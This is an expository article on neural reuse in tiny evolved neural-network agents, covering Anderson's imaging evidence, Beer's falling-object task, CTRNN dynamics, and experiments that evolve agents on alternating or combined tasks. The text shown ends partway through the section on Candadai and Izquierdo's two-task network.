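# Neural reuse in minimally cognitive agents and what it means for modular explanation

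## What neural reuse is and what a minimally cognitive agent is

Neural reuse is the use of the same neural components for two or more tasks, either at once or after further evolution or learning. The components may be single neurons, small circuits or whole brain regions. The idea comes from neuroscience, but some of the closest tests of it use simulated creatures whose nervous systems have about a dozen neurons. Researchers can record every neuron in such a creature at every instant, and silence any one to see which behaviour fails. Most of these experiments date from 2008 to 2020.

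A network with six neurons between its sensors and its motors could handle two tasks, A and B, in several ways. In one arrangement, neurons 1 to 3 handle task A and neurons 4 to 6 handle task B, so we can understand the network by studying each group separately. In another, all six neurons take part in both tasks. What neuron 2 contributes may then depend on which task is under way, and it is no longer obvious how to divide the network into parts that make sense separately. The overlap can also be partial, with only neurons 3 and 4, for example, serving both tasks. Which arrangement appears when nobody designs the network, and can we still explain a network piece by piece when its tasks share neurons?

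### Anderson's thesis and the imaging evidence

Neuroscientists long assumed that each brain region has a speciality. Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, was the textbook region for language, but experiments have also found it active when people prepare movements, imitate actions and listen to music. In *Neural reuse*, Michael Anderson (2010) argued that such cases are typical. He proposed that evolution and normal development commonly put existing circuits to new uses, often while keeping the old ones, because adapting a circuit tends to take fewer resources than growing a new one.

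Anderson distinguishes between a neural circuit's "working" and its "uses". The working is a fixed, low-level operation the circuit performs on its inputs. The uses are the tasks it contributes to, and there may be many, such as reading a word or reaching for a cup. The working stays much the same from one use to the next, but the circuit combines with a different set of other circuits.

The main evidence for neural reuse comes from Anderson's analysis of 1,469 functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) experiments in eleven domains, including vision, language, emotion, mathematics and the execution of actions. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and experimenters usually subtract the activity in a control task from the activity in the task of interest to isolate the activity that belongs to the mental operation under study. Anderson divided the cortex into 998 small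 regions, of which 968 were active in at least one experiment. Of those 968, 889 (about 92%) were active in two or more domains, and the average was 4.3 domains. The domains used overlapping regions but differed in which regions tended to be active together.

Two further predictions concern evolutionary age. Older regions have had more time to acquire uses, so they should serve more domains. Newer abilities can draw on parts from all over the brain, so their activity should be more scattered. Anderson found both patterns, though the support for the first is weak. Because there is no agreed dating of brain regions, Anderson treated those towards the back of the brain as older, while acknowledging that this is an oversimplification. The correlation between position and number of domains was −0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Activity for language, a newer ability, was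 the most scattered of the domains tested.

The amount of reuse counted depends on the size of the regions. When Anderson used 66 large regions instead of the 998 small ones, the average rose from 4.3 domains per region to about nine. Even a small region contains millions of neurons, so two tasks could activate the same region while using different neurons. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* gives this possibility some support, reporting from fine-grained patterns in fMRI data that every region of cortex contains spatially separate populations specialised for different categories of task. In the insula, a fold of cortex active in a great many experiments, *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes* distinguishes zones that are general across domains from zones that are selective. The imaging evidence for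 shared regions is therefore strong, but it is only weak evidence that tasks share neurons.

Recordings of neural activity give more direct evidence about sharing at a finer grain. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) trained mice to compare a stimulus with one held in memory and to report the answer after a delay. They looked for subspaces, which are sets of directions in a network's activity. Each direction can combine the activity of many neurons. Subspaces specialised for processing a stimulus or holding a memory were used again later in the task, for new stimuli and other kinds of memory. This is reuse between stages of a single task, which is narrower than reuse between language and movement.

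Anderson grants that neural plasticity, the brain's capacity to change its own connections, is a kind of reuse, but he distinguishes his thesis from the usual picture of plasticity in three ways. First, a circuit can keep acquiring uses after its original function is established. Second, reuse doesn't require an unusual event, unlike the familiar case of plasticity in which a healthy region takes over work after a stroke. Third, the circuit itself need not change much, since new connections to other parts of the brain may be enough.

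### A crab neuron with two rhythms

Researchers can test for neural reuse in single neurons in small animals, but not in the human brain. The stomatogastric ganglion of the crab *Cancer borealis* is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles in two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm filters food and repeats about once a second. The gastric mill rhythm moves teeth inside the stomach to chew food, and repeats about every ten seconds. Physiologists have identified every neuron in both circuits and mapped the connections.

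The lateral posterior gastric (LPG) neuron normally fires only with the pyloric (filtering) rhythm. Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz (2024), in *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, studied it in ganglia bathed in a neuropeptide, a small signalling molecule that the crab's own nervous system releases. Under the peptide, LPG takes part in both rhythms, with long, slow bursts in time with chewing and short, fast bursts in time with filtering. The experimenters then filled the two LPG cells with dye and killed them with light. In the intact circuit, the pyloric rhythm had sped up and slowed down at different phases of each chewing cycle. Both effects disappeared without LPG, so the neuron helps link the two rhythms. Recordings in *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* show two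 other neurons, IC and VD, also firing in time with both rhythms.

The crab's LPG neuron is a clear case of one neuron in two circuits, but it takes on its second role only when a peptide alters how the cells behave. A multifunctional network would perform several tasks with the same fixed parameters, without a peptide or any change to its connections. Researchers used simulations to find out whether such a network is possible and how it works internally.

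### Why Beer proposed minimally cognitive agents

Recording from real neurons often means separating them from the body, as when researchers study a crab's ganglion in a dish, cut off from the stomach it would normally move. But an animal's behaviour depends on its nervous system, body and surroundings all at once. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Randall Beer (2003) argued that nobody could yet measure and control all three together in any animal, and that even with the data, scientists would lack the concepts and mathematics to make sense of them.

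Beer's remedy, first proposed in 1996, followed a method from physics. Galileo worked out the laws of motion by imagining planes without friction, and physicists could add friction back later. Beer wanted "frictionless brains", simulated agents simple enough to analyse completely. Their tasks also had to be simple, but not so simple that a reflex would be enough. Beer therefore aimed at minimally cognitive behaviour, "the simplest behavior that raises issues of genuine cognitive interest". A minimally cognitive agent is a simulated agent with a body and a very small network that performs a task of this kind. Beer and colleagues built agents for several such tasks. *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents Integrating Vision, Locomotion* (Gallagher and Beer, 1999) describes another agent, which had to catch a falling object after its sensors had stopped working.

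Beer did not offer these agents as models of any particular animal, and he accepted that many details of an analysis would depend on arbitrary choices about the body and the task. In *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, Brancazio and Meyer (2023) argue that minimal agents are valuable because they can produce behaviour that theorists had assumed to require internal representations, and so show that the assumption was mistaken. This value does not depend on whether the agents themselves count as cognitive.

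### The falling-object task

In the best-known of Beer's tasks, the agent is a disc, 30 units across, that can move only left and right along the ground. An object falls towards it from above, starting up to 50 units to either side. The agent should end up underneath the object if it is a circle and well away from it if it is a line. Beer's 1996 experiments included this version and another with diamonds in place of lines, and the 2003 analysis concerns the best agent from the diamond version.

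The agent gets all its visual information from seven rays spread over an angle of 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, the matching sensory neuron receives an input, which is stronger the closer the object is. In the replication reported in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents* (Candadai and Izquierdo, 2018), the rays are 265 units long, and the circle's diameter and the line's length are both 30 units.

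In Beer's 2003 agent, seven sensory neurons sent signals to five interneurons, which are neurons that lie between the sensory and motor neurons. Each interneuron was connected to all the others. Two motor neurons pushed the body in opposite directions. The whole nervous system had 14 neurons.

The agent's score on each trial depends only on its horizontal distance from the object when the object reaches its level. If $d$ is this distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the agent scores $1 - |d|$ on a circle trial and $|d|$ on a line trial. Candadai and Izquierdo capped the distance at 45 units, so an agent that finishes 9 units from the object has $d = 0.2$ and scores 0.8 if the object was a circle or 0.2 if it was a line.

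Beer's best agent moved to tell the shapes apart, which would be hard to do from a single early reading of seven coarse rays. It first centred itself under any object, then swept from side to side beneath it. The sweeps shrank until the agent came to rest under a circle, whereas it made one large movement away from a diamond. It averaged 97% on 10,000 random trials. Beer also swapped one shape for the other at different moments of the fall. A swap could affect the outcome until very late, and there was no single moment at which the outcome became fixed. Beer found no neuron or group of neurons that worked as a circle detector. The same interneurons were active repeatedly in both circle and diamond trials.

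### The equation behind each neuron

These agents run on a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. "Recurrent" means that the neurons feed back on one another, and "continuous-time" that their states change smoothly instead of jumping from one value to the next. Each neuron $i$ in a network of $N$ neurons obeys

$$\tau_i \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j+\theta_j)\big) + I_i$$

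The symbols have these meanings:

- $s_i$ is the state of neuron $i$, roughly its level of excitation, and $ds_i/dt$ is the rate at which that state changes.
- $\tau_i$ is the time constant. A neuron with a large $\tau_i$ responds sluggishly.
- $w_{ji}$ is the strength, or weight, of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. Positive weights excite and negative weights inhibit.
- $\theta_j$ is the bias of neuron $j$, which sets how easily it turns on, and $g_j$ is its gain, which sets how abruptly.
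- $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The whole term $\sigma(g_j(s_j+\theta_j))$ is the output of neuron $j$.
- $I_i$ is input from outside the network, such as a signal from a ray.

The term $-s_i$ is a leak: with no input at all, the state drains away to zero.

A computer cannot follow a smooth curve exactly, so it advances in small steps. Gallagher and Beer used Euler's method with a step of 0.1, as did Candadai and Izquierdo. At each step, the method multiplies the current rate of change by 0.1 and adds the result to the state.

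Here is one such step with invented numbers. Neuron 1 has state $s_1 = 1.0$, time constant $\tau_1 = 2$ and external input $I_1 = 0.5$. Its only incoming connection is from neuron 2, with weight $w_{21} = 4$. Neuron 2 has state 1.5, bias −0.5 and gain 1, so its output is $\sigma(1.5 - 0.5) = \sigma(1) \approx 0.731$. The right-hand side of the equation is then

$$-1.0 + 4 \times 0.731 + 0.5 \approx 2.424$$

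Dividing by the time constant gives a rate of change of 1.212. Over a step of 0.1, the state rises by about 0.121, from 1.0 to 1.121. The computer does the same for every other neuron, moves the body according to the motor neurons' outputs, works out what the rays now hit, and starts again.

### How a genetic algorithm sets the parameters

A genetic algorithm finds the weights, biases and time constants by trial, selection and random variation, so nobody chooses them by hand. Candadai and Izquierdo's version is typical and simple enough to describe in full.

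Each candidate agent is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, one for every parameter. An agent with five interneurons needs 86 of them. The program scales weights to between −5 and 5 and biases to between −4 and 4, so an entry of 0.2 for a weight becomes 1.0. The search starts with 100 random lists. The program builds an agent from each, runs it through the trials (eight falls for circles and eight for lines) and averages the scores. It keeps the top 4% and fills the rest of the next generation with copies of them, altered by small random amounts. If the entry of 0.2 changes to 0.3 in one copy, that agent has a weight of 1.5, and the next round of trials tests whether the change helped. For a single task, Candadai and Izquierdo repeated this for 1,000 generations and ran the entire search 100 times from different random starts, because searches often get stuck. Only seven of Beer's 14 searches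 on circles and diamonds produced an agent that scored above 90%.

The algorithm selects only on the score, with no preference for how the neurons are arranged. Beer considers this one of the method's main advantages because it keeps the researcher's own ideas about how to do the task largely out of the result. If neurons in an evolved network turn out to serve two tasks, the researcher didn't design them to do so. The choice of task, body and network size still restricts what can evolve.

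### Terms for taking a network apart

An **attractor** is a state, or a cycle of states, that a network settles into when its input is held fixed. In the worked example, if neuron 1's input and neuron 2's output never changed, each step would move neuron 1's state 5% of the remaining distance to 3.424, where the leak exactly balances the input. This value is an attractor because the state would settle there from any starting point. To find the attractors of an evolved agent, Candadai and Izquierdo hold the object in one position relative to the agent and let the network run until it settles.

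In normal behaviour the object keeps moving. **Transient dynamics** is the path of a network's activity while its input keeps changing and it has not settled. Suppose that after ten steps, with neuron 1 at about 1.97, the external input drops from 0.5 to −2.5. The resting point moves from 3.424 to 0.424, and the state turns back before it gets near the old resting point. The network in Beer's agent stays unsettled in this way throughout a trial. Its neurons lag behind what the rays register, so the body overshoots the object's midline and sweeps from side to side.

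Making a **lesion** means silencing a component or holding it fixed to see which performance suffers; machine learning researchers call this ablation. Killing the crab's LPG neurons was a lesion. Simulation allows more precise lesions. Beer suspected that one interneuron ended the agent's last sweep under a circle by inhibiting another, so he cut the connection between them at that moment in the circle's fall. The agent overshot and then avoided circles that it would otherwise have caught.

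A lesion that impairs one task and spares another may do so only because the impaired task is harder. In a **double dissociation**, damage to one part impairs task A and spares task B, while damage to another part does the reverse, so difficulty alone cannot explain both results. For example, an agent might miss circles but still avoid lines without neuron 2, and catch circles but no longer avoid lines without neuron 5. Neuropsychologists have long relied on double dissociations among patients with brain injuries, though Anderson denies that they are enough to show how a brain is organised.

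A **module** is a part of a system that does one job and can be damaged, changed or studied largely apart from the rest. Anderson borrows the philosopher Peter Carruthers's example of a hi-fi system built from separate units, whose owner can replace the speakers and keep the tape deck. Psychologists in the 1980s often meant something stricter. Under the definition quoted in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*, a module must be innate, hardwired and devoted to one kind of content. The looser sense is the relevant one for small evolved networks, which have little or no innate knowledge.

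A **modular explanation** accounts for a system's behaviour by dividing the system into modules, explaining each alone and combining the accounts. An engineer can explain the hi-fi this way by describing how the deck reads a tape and how the speakers turn a current into sound, then adding that a cable connects them through an amplifier. Anderson contrasts the hi-fi with a boom-box in which the radio and the tape player share chips and transistors. Changing a chip to improve the radio may well change how the tapes sound. Philosophers disagree about whether modular explanation still works for such a machine.

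## Networks evolved on two opposite tasks in turn

In *Adaptability and Neural Reuse in Minimally Cognitive Agents*, Setzler and Izquierdo (2017) tested Anderson's claim that evolution puts old circuits to new uses. They repeatedly switched a population of falling-object agents between two tasks as it evolved. If old networks are good starting points for new ones, the population should need fewer generations to adapt after each switch, and the networks for the two tasks should resemble each other.

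### Two tasks with inverted rewards

The agent has the same layout of neurons as Beer's. Setzler and Izquierdo made the left and right halves of the network mirror images, so its 70 connections need only 36 separate weights. Biases, time constants and gain bring the total to 47 parameters.

The genetic algorithm is much like Candadai and Izquierdo's, except that each new agent has two parents. The program mixes the parents' genotypes, which are lists of numbers, and adds a small random number to every entry in the result. Weights again range from −5 to 5, and time constants from 1 to 2.

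In Task A, the agent must catch circles and avoid lines. In Task B, it must catch lines and avoid circles. The score again depends on the agent's final distance from each object, averaged over 24 falls. Task B exchanges the scoring rules for circles and lines, which turns every score into its complement:

$$F_B = 1 - F_A$$

An agent that scores 95% on Task A must score 5% on Task B. No single network can be good at both, so a population can at best get better at changing from one kind of network to the other.

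The population starts on one task. As soon as its best agent reaches 95%, the program swaps to the opposite task, and it keeps swapping this way until generation 2,500. The score never includes a bonus for agents that are easy to convert from one task to the other.

### Ninety-eight swaps in one run

Setzler and Izquierdo describe one run in detail. The population took about 500 generations to first reach 95% on Task A, and about 500 more to reach it on Task B. After that, each swap took between 1 and 30 generations. The run reached 98 swaps, so the last 96 averaged roughly 16 generations each.

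When Task A first returned, the best score fell but stayed above the 50% expected from random behaviour. The agent that had just reached 95% on Task B scored only 5% on Task A, so another member of the population must already have been better than chance at Task A.

The population may therefore still contain networks that can do the old task, even though its best network can't. Leuzzi, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms*, found this when they evolved controllers for groups of five simulated robots that fetch boxes of a target colour. After the target colour changed, the best controller for the new colour had forgotten the old task, but some others in the population could still do it, and the population could draw on them if that task came back.

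A population could switch quickly between tasks without any reuse if it contained two unrelated kinds of network, one for each task. To rule this out, we need to know how similar the networks for the two tasks are.

### Regions of meta-fitness

Setzler and Izquierdo's explanation is that the population finds a region of "meta-fitness", a part of the space of genotypes where good solutions to Task A lie close to good solutions to Task B. This space has 47 dimensions, one for each parameter. Each solution is still good at only one task, but a small change converts it into a good solution to the other.

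They first looked for such a region with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They applied it to the populations at the first four swaps (A1, B1, A2 and B2). The first direction captured 73.1% of the variation and the second only 1.7%. On a map of these two directions, the population made a long move from A1 to B1, then short ones to A2 and B2. The map leaves out about a quarter of the variation. Also, a population that adapts within a few generations has little time to move far, so the short moves partly reflect the fast adaptation.

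The second test doesn't have this problem. Setzler and Izquierdo took the best agent from A1 and the best from A2, which were equally good at Task A, and made many altered copies of each by changing every parameter by a random amount of up to 0.2. Most copies of the A1 agent still scored highly, while the scores of the A2 agent's copies were spread much more evenly.

A flat spread could by itself mean only that the A2 agent is fragile, since a copy that scores 50% on Task A is no use for Task B either. Only the copies with the lowest Task A scores do well on Task B, where a copy that scores 10% on Task A scores 90%. The case for meta-fitness therefore depends both on behaviour varying widely around A2 and on evolution having found a 95% solution to Task B a short distance away.

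The repeated swaps may be enough to explain how the population came to be close to solutions of both kinds. After each swap, the agents with the most descendants are those whose altered copies happen to do well on the new task. Over many swaps, this favours lineages close to both kinds of solution, even though selection depends only on the current score. *Evolvability ES* (2019) instead makes this property an explicit goal, and describes a search for parameters whose near neighbours behave in many different ways.

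### How far apart two genotypes are

The third test used the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between genotypes $x$ and $y$:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{47}(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

For scale, the average squared difference between two values drawn at random between −1 and 1 is 2/3. Over 47 parameters this adds up to about 31.3, so two random sets of parameters are typically about √31.3 ≈ 5.6 apart.

| Pair of genotypes | Distance |
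|---|---|
| Opposite corners of the space | 13.7 |
| Two genotypes drawn at random | about 5.6 |
| Every parameter shifted by 0.2 | 1.37 |
| Every parameter shifted by 0.1 | 0.69 |

The last row also gives the typical size of a single mutation, because the random numbers added to each entry have a standard deviation of 0.1. The altered copies in the sampling test were at most 1.37 from the original, about a quarter of the distance between two random genotypes.

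Setzler and Izquierdo measured the distances between the best agents at successive swaps. They compared these with the distances between agents evolved only on Task A and agents evolved only on Task B. Agents from the same swapping run were usually much closer together than the single-task agents were. Agents from different swapping runs were far apart, so each run seems to have found its own meta-fitness region.

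The comparison is biased towards the hypothesis, though, because successive agents in one run are related. We would expect them to be closer than unrelated agents even if the swaps had no effect on where the population settled. A stricter control would compare the swapping runs that adapted faster with those that reached the threshold but didn't speed up.

Distance also has weaknesses as a measure of reuse. It treats all parameters alike, although a shift of 0.1 changes a weight by 0.5 and a time constant by only 0.05. It also depends on how the neurons are numbered. Swapping the outer and inner pairs of interneurons, along with all their connections, changes the genotype but not the agent's behaviour, so two separate runs could arrive at the same circuit and still be far apart. Finally, a small distance doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, since the agents at A2 and B2 are close together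 but do opposite things.

### What carries over between the tasks

Drawings of the best networks at A2 and B2 look nearly identical, and the two agents move in much the same way. Each scans back and forth under the object several times, then either centres itself or leaves. Setzler and Izquierdo show the same resemblance within pairs of agents from three other runs. Two of those pairs share a strategy but have different networks from each other, and the third pair uses another strategy.

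This is good evidence that the later network inherited most of its structure from the earlier one. The inheritance counts as neural reuse in the sense that the same components are used again after further evolution. But no network in the experiment performs both tasks, so if we examined the agent at B2 alone, we would not have to explain how one neuron serves two tasks at once.

The tasks are also very similar. Both require the agent to tell a circle from a line, and they differ only in what it should do next. Someone who has learned to press the left button for red and the right for green, and then has to do the reverse, still sees the colours in the same way. The agents probably keep the same scanning and discrimination, while a few changes determine which shape leads to which movement. This is a guess, because Setzler and Izquierdo did not trace what individual neurons do. They chose similar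 tasks deliberately, and they acknowledge that theories of neural reuse are mainly about circuits with very different functions. Reuse between language and movement, as in Anderson's imaging data, would involve functions that differ much more than these two tasks do.

Only nine of the 40 swapping runs showed the effect. Seventeen never reached 95% on even the first task, and another 14 reached it but showed no sign of adapting faster over time. Setzler and Izquierdo point out that some of these runs might have improved with more than 2,500 generations. The experiment shows that alternating tasks can lead evolution to a shared structure without help from the designer, but it gives little reason to expect that this will usually happen.

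### Neighbouring solutions in other systems

Researchers have since found similar regions in much larger searches. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) evolved self-replicating computer programs in two environments, each of which rewarded logical tasks that the other penalised. They then tested every variant of each population's most common program with one or two changed instructions, more than three million per program. When the environment had alternated about every 30 generations, the median number of variants perfectly suited to the opposite environment was 45,802.5 per program. The median was 4,556 with changes about every 300 generations, and 1 in a constant environment.

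Like the agents at A2, these programs are close to a boundary between two ways of behaving. The trade-off between the environments was again too strong for one program to do well in both. The effect depended on how often the environment changed, which may matter for the agents too. The agents' task changed as soon as one of them reached 95%, so the population had no time to evolve a more specialised solution.

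The tasks also affect whether such regions evolve. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) evolved simulated gene networks on 105 pairs of alternating target patterns. For two of the 15 pairs they analysed closely, solutions to the two targets were only a few mutations apart, as would be expected from Setzler and Izquierdo's work. For two other pairs, a single network came to produce both targets, using its starting condition as a cue. In many cases, populations did not become more evolvable.

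Petak and colleagues also found that populations kept drifting. Even when an old target returned, the genotypes never moved back towards their earlier positions, so fast readaptation doesn't require a return to the old network. Networks from changing environments were generally more robust to mutation than those from constant ones, but in Setzler and Izquierdo's example the agent at A2 was the less robust of the two, which is another reason not to generalise from one pair of tasks.

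In the recent experiment most similar to the inverted tasks, the agent's controls are reversed. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training networks on tasks that change. One method, an evolution strategy, keeps a single network and repeatedly moves it towards its best-scoring altered copies. This method had the best balance between learning the new task and remembering the old one in eight of 18 settings, and no reinforcement learning method had the best balance in any. But on two control problems, Acrobot and Mountain Car, the evolution strategy learned only one arrangement of the controls. When the controls were swapped, almost all the altered copies scored alike, so selection had no basis for favouring some over others.

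Nisioti and colleagues link success to a "shared neighborhood", measured as the proportion of altered copies that solve both the current and the next task. This is stricter than meta-fitness, which needs only neighbours that are each good at one task. Setzler and Izquierdo's inverted rewards would make a shared neighbourhood in this sense impossible, because no copy could solve both tasks.

The same sampling test works on language models. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how many of the altered copies improved at a given task. The proportion was higher for larger models. Across seven tasks in mathematics, coding, writing and chemistry, the copies tended to improve on one task and get worse on others. Some of the gains were superficial. When Gan and Isola combined the answers of 50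 selected copies on a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of the final accuracy came from putting answers in the required format, and 12.3 from solving problems the original model got wrong. On the same problem set, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that random changes produced better copies for 12 of 18 models.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. After the network was trained on several kinds of curve, its neighbours included specialists in different kinds, whereas after training only on straight lines, they all behaved much alike. This resembles the contrast between A2 and A1, in that more varied tasks led to more varied neighbours. Gan and Isola trained their network on a mixture of curves instead of alternating between tasks, so alternation may not be essential.

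### One agent with two opposite behaviours

In the swapping experiment, the network changes by evolution after the program switches the task. An agent that had to switch between opposite behaviours by itself, within one lifetime, would need both in the same network. *Sooner than Expected* (Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann, 2016) proposes a very simple task of this kind, called "Wankelmut", German for the habit of constantly changing one's mind.

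The agent lives on a row of cells whose "quality" rises from one end to the other. It senses the quality on its left and right and can move one cell at a time. It must climb until the quality passes an upper threshold, then go down until it falls below a lower one, then climb again. Halfway up the slope, the sensors give the same readings in both phases, so the agent has to remember which way it is going, which takes only one bit of memory. A program of a few lines solves the task, and so do small networks the researchers designed by hand.

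Evolution from scratch did not solve the task. The fuller account in *Wankelmut* (2021) covers 20 settings with 30 runs each, using a simple recurrent network and a CTRNN, each with 11 neurons. The researchers tried four ways of scoring the agents. When they rewarded the agent at every step for being in the right area, it stopped just short of the threshold and collected points there without having to turn round. When they rewarded correct turns, the CTRNNs zigzagged across the row regardless of what they sensed. The best simple recurrent networks climbed and turned once, but never turned back.

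Schmickl and his co-authors offer two explanations. First, changes that produce downhill movement tend to destroy the connections that produced uphill movement. Also, the second behaviour and the switch between behaviours are each useless without the other. They conclude that evolution will fail on such tasks unless the method encourages modules and protects those that already work. They note that alternating goals between generations is one way to encourage modules.

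The results don't support such a general conclusion. Each search ran for only 300 generations with 150 agents, whereas the population in the swapping run that Setzler and Izquierdo describe needed about 500 generations to learn its first task. When the researchers instead started from the weights of a hand-designed network, three of the four scoring methods led to nearly optimal agents. The modular layout helped the search get started, but evolution then added connections between neurons and layers that the designers had left unconnected, so the best-performing network had a flatter structure than the original.

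### Transfer along a series of tasks

A series of tasks can also become harder, with each task building on the last. In *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on such series. In one, a network had to determine whether the number of ones among its inputs was odd or even, first for two inputs and eventually for six. A circuit that solves the problem for two inputs can form part of a circuit for three, so reuse should help.

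Two evolutionary methods, CMA-ES and NEAT, completed the series. CMA-ES adjusts the weights of a fixed network, while NEAT also adds neurons and connections. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did not get past the first level. Yet PPO solved the six-input problem perfectly when trained on it from the start, while NEAT did slightly worse without the easier levels. PPO evidently had trouble moving from one task to the next, and NEAT benefited from what it had already evolved.

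The benefit did not extend to a more complex robot body. In a maze where a simple round robot had to visit seven points in order, NEAT reached five on average and PPO reached one. When NEAT had to control an ant-like body in the same maze, it too reached only the first point. Transfer can also depend on which task comes first. *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026) reports that learning to control a simulated hopping or walking robot could help with a swimming one, whereas starting with the swimmer helped little with the others and sometimes did harm.

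In another task series from Nisioti and colleagues' 2025 study, a network had to learn logical operations over nine levels while still performing all the earlier ones. Extra inputs specified which operation to carry out. CMA-ES evolved a network that completed all nine levels without any special encouragement to form modules. The Wankelmut agent has no input specifying its current goal and must keep track of it itself, which suggests that the hard part of its task is evolving the memory and the switch, more than fitting two behaviours into one network. The logic series shows that one evolved network can perform many operations, but the scores alone don't show whether those operations share neurons or use separate parts of the network.

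## One small network that sorts objects and balances a pole

To find out whether two behaviours share neurons, researchers need a network they can examine while it performs each one. Three earlier experiments produced such networks, but in each experiment the agent's body, motors or sensors changed along with the task.

Izquierdo and Bührmann (2008), in *Analysis of a Dynamical Recurrent Neural Network*, evolved one CTRNN for both walking and chemotaxis (steering by the concentration of a chemical). The network kept the same parameters but controlled a different body in each task. The bodies respond differently to the same motor signals, so the network soon receives different inputs and its activity diverges. In a *Research Statement*, Izquierdo describes this line of work as showing that feedback through the environment can drive one circuit to produce different behaviours, without rewiring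 or modulation.

In *Environmental Feedback Drives Multiple Behaviors from the Same Neural Circuit*, Williams and Beer (2013) had one network perform different tasks through different motor systems. Each motor system produced qualitatively different feedback from the environment, which drove the same neurons differently.

In *The Evolution and Analysis of Action Switching in Embodied Agents*, Agmon and Beer (2014) gave an agent different sensors for different behaviours but the same motors. Agmon describes a closely related agent with six interneurons in *Action Switching in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*. This agent must move between two kinds of food to keep two nutrients from running out. Each food gives off its own chemical, and the agent has a separate pair of sensors for each chemical. Two more sensors measure how much of each nutrient is left. When Agmon held one nutrient near empty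 and the other full, the agent went to the food that supplied the scarce one and stayed there. The nutrient sensors therefore act as a built-in signal of which behaviour is needed.

In all three cases, the change of body, motors or sensors could explain much of the change in behaviour. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018) removed that possibility.

### Two tasks for one body

In the experiment, the agent's body, its seven rays, its two motor neurons and every parameter of its network stay the same between tasks. The network also receives no input specifying which task is under way, whereas many other multi-task networks receive a separate signal for each task.

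One task is the familiar one of catching circles and avoiding lines. The other is pole balancing, which researchers have used as a test problem for learning controllers since the 1960s. A pole stands on a hinge attached to a movable base, which has to move left and right to keep the pole from falling over. Here the agent takes the place of the base and detects the pole with the same rays it uses to detect falling objects.

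The tasks differ in how the world responds to the agent's movements. A circle keeps falling whatever the agent does, and the agent can change only the horizontal distance between them. A pole reacts to its base. In textbook mechanics, a uniform pole of length $\ell$ that leans at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical obeys

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = \frac{3}{2\ell}\,\big(g\sin\theta - a\cos\theta\big)$$

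where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $a$ is the sideways acceleration of the base, counted as positive towards the side on which the pole leans. If the base doesn't accelerate, $a$ is zero and the pole leans further and further. To push it back, the base has to accelerate towards the lean by more than $g\tan\theta$, which is about 0.86 metres per second squared for a lean of 5 degrees. Moving at a steady speed makes no difference to the pole, although it would bring the agent closer to a falling circle or take it further away.

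The objects can also produce different patterns on the rays. The pole crosses only one ray at a time, while a circle or a line can cross several. So although no input labels the task, the agent's sensory input often contains enough information to tell the two tasks apart.

### Where the 32 parameters come from

The agent has two interneurons, compared with five in the agent that Beer analysed in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception*. Its network has 32 parameters, a number we can derive from the layout.

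The network has seven sensory neurons, $N$ interneurons and two motor neurons. Each sensory neuron connects to every interneuron. Each interneuron connects to every interneuron, including itself, and to both motor neurons. Each interneuron and motor neuron has its own bias and time constant, while the sensory neurons all share one bias and one time constant.

| Parameters | $N$ interneurons | $N = 2$ | $N = 5$ |
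|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from sensory neurons to interneurons | $7N$ | 14 | 35 |
| Weights among interneurons | $N^2$ | 4 | 25 |
| Weights from interneurons to motor neurons | $2N$ | 4 | 10 |
| Biases and time constants of interneurons | $2N$ | 4 | 10 |
| Biases and time constants of motor neurons | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Values that all sensory neurons share | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | $N^2 + 11N + 6$ | **32** | **86** |

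By the same formula, a network with one interneuron would have 18.

The network has no direct connections from sensory neurons to motor neurons, so input from the seven rays can affect the agent's movements only through two interneurons. This makes the network unusually easy to study, because the state of both interneurons can be plotted as a single point on a two-dimensional graph, with one neuron on each axis. An observer can see the point's whole path during a trial.

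### How well the agents performed

Candadai and Izquierdo first evolved specialist networks, each on a single task. They found that a network needed two interneurons to do well on either task. The best two-interneuron specialists scored 98.5% and 98.4% on their respective tasks.

They then tested each specialist on the task it had not evolved for, and it did about as badly as agents with random parameters, or only a little better. This control shows that the tasks make different demands, at least on networks evolved for only one of them. If skill at sorting objects automatically brought skill at balancing poles, a network that could do both would be much less interesting, because it would have only one problem to solve.

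When selection depended on both tasks, the best agent scored 95.8% on one and 95.4% on the other. Both scores exceed the 95% that Setzler and Izquierdo had treated as success on a single task, but they fall short of perfect by roughly three times as much as the specialists' scores do. Two neurons may have too little capacity to do both tasks as well as the specialists do one, or good parameters for both may be harder to find. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

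### The same neurons

Candadai and Izquierdo looked for reuse at three levels: the network's structure, its attractors and its transient dynamics. They treat these as successive tests. The network may use the same neurons for two tasks but settle into different states, or it may settle into the same states by different paths.

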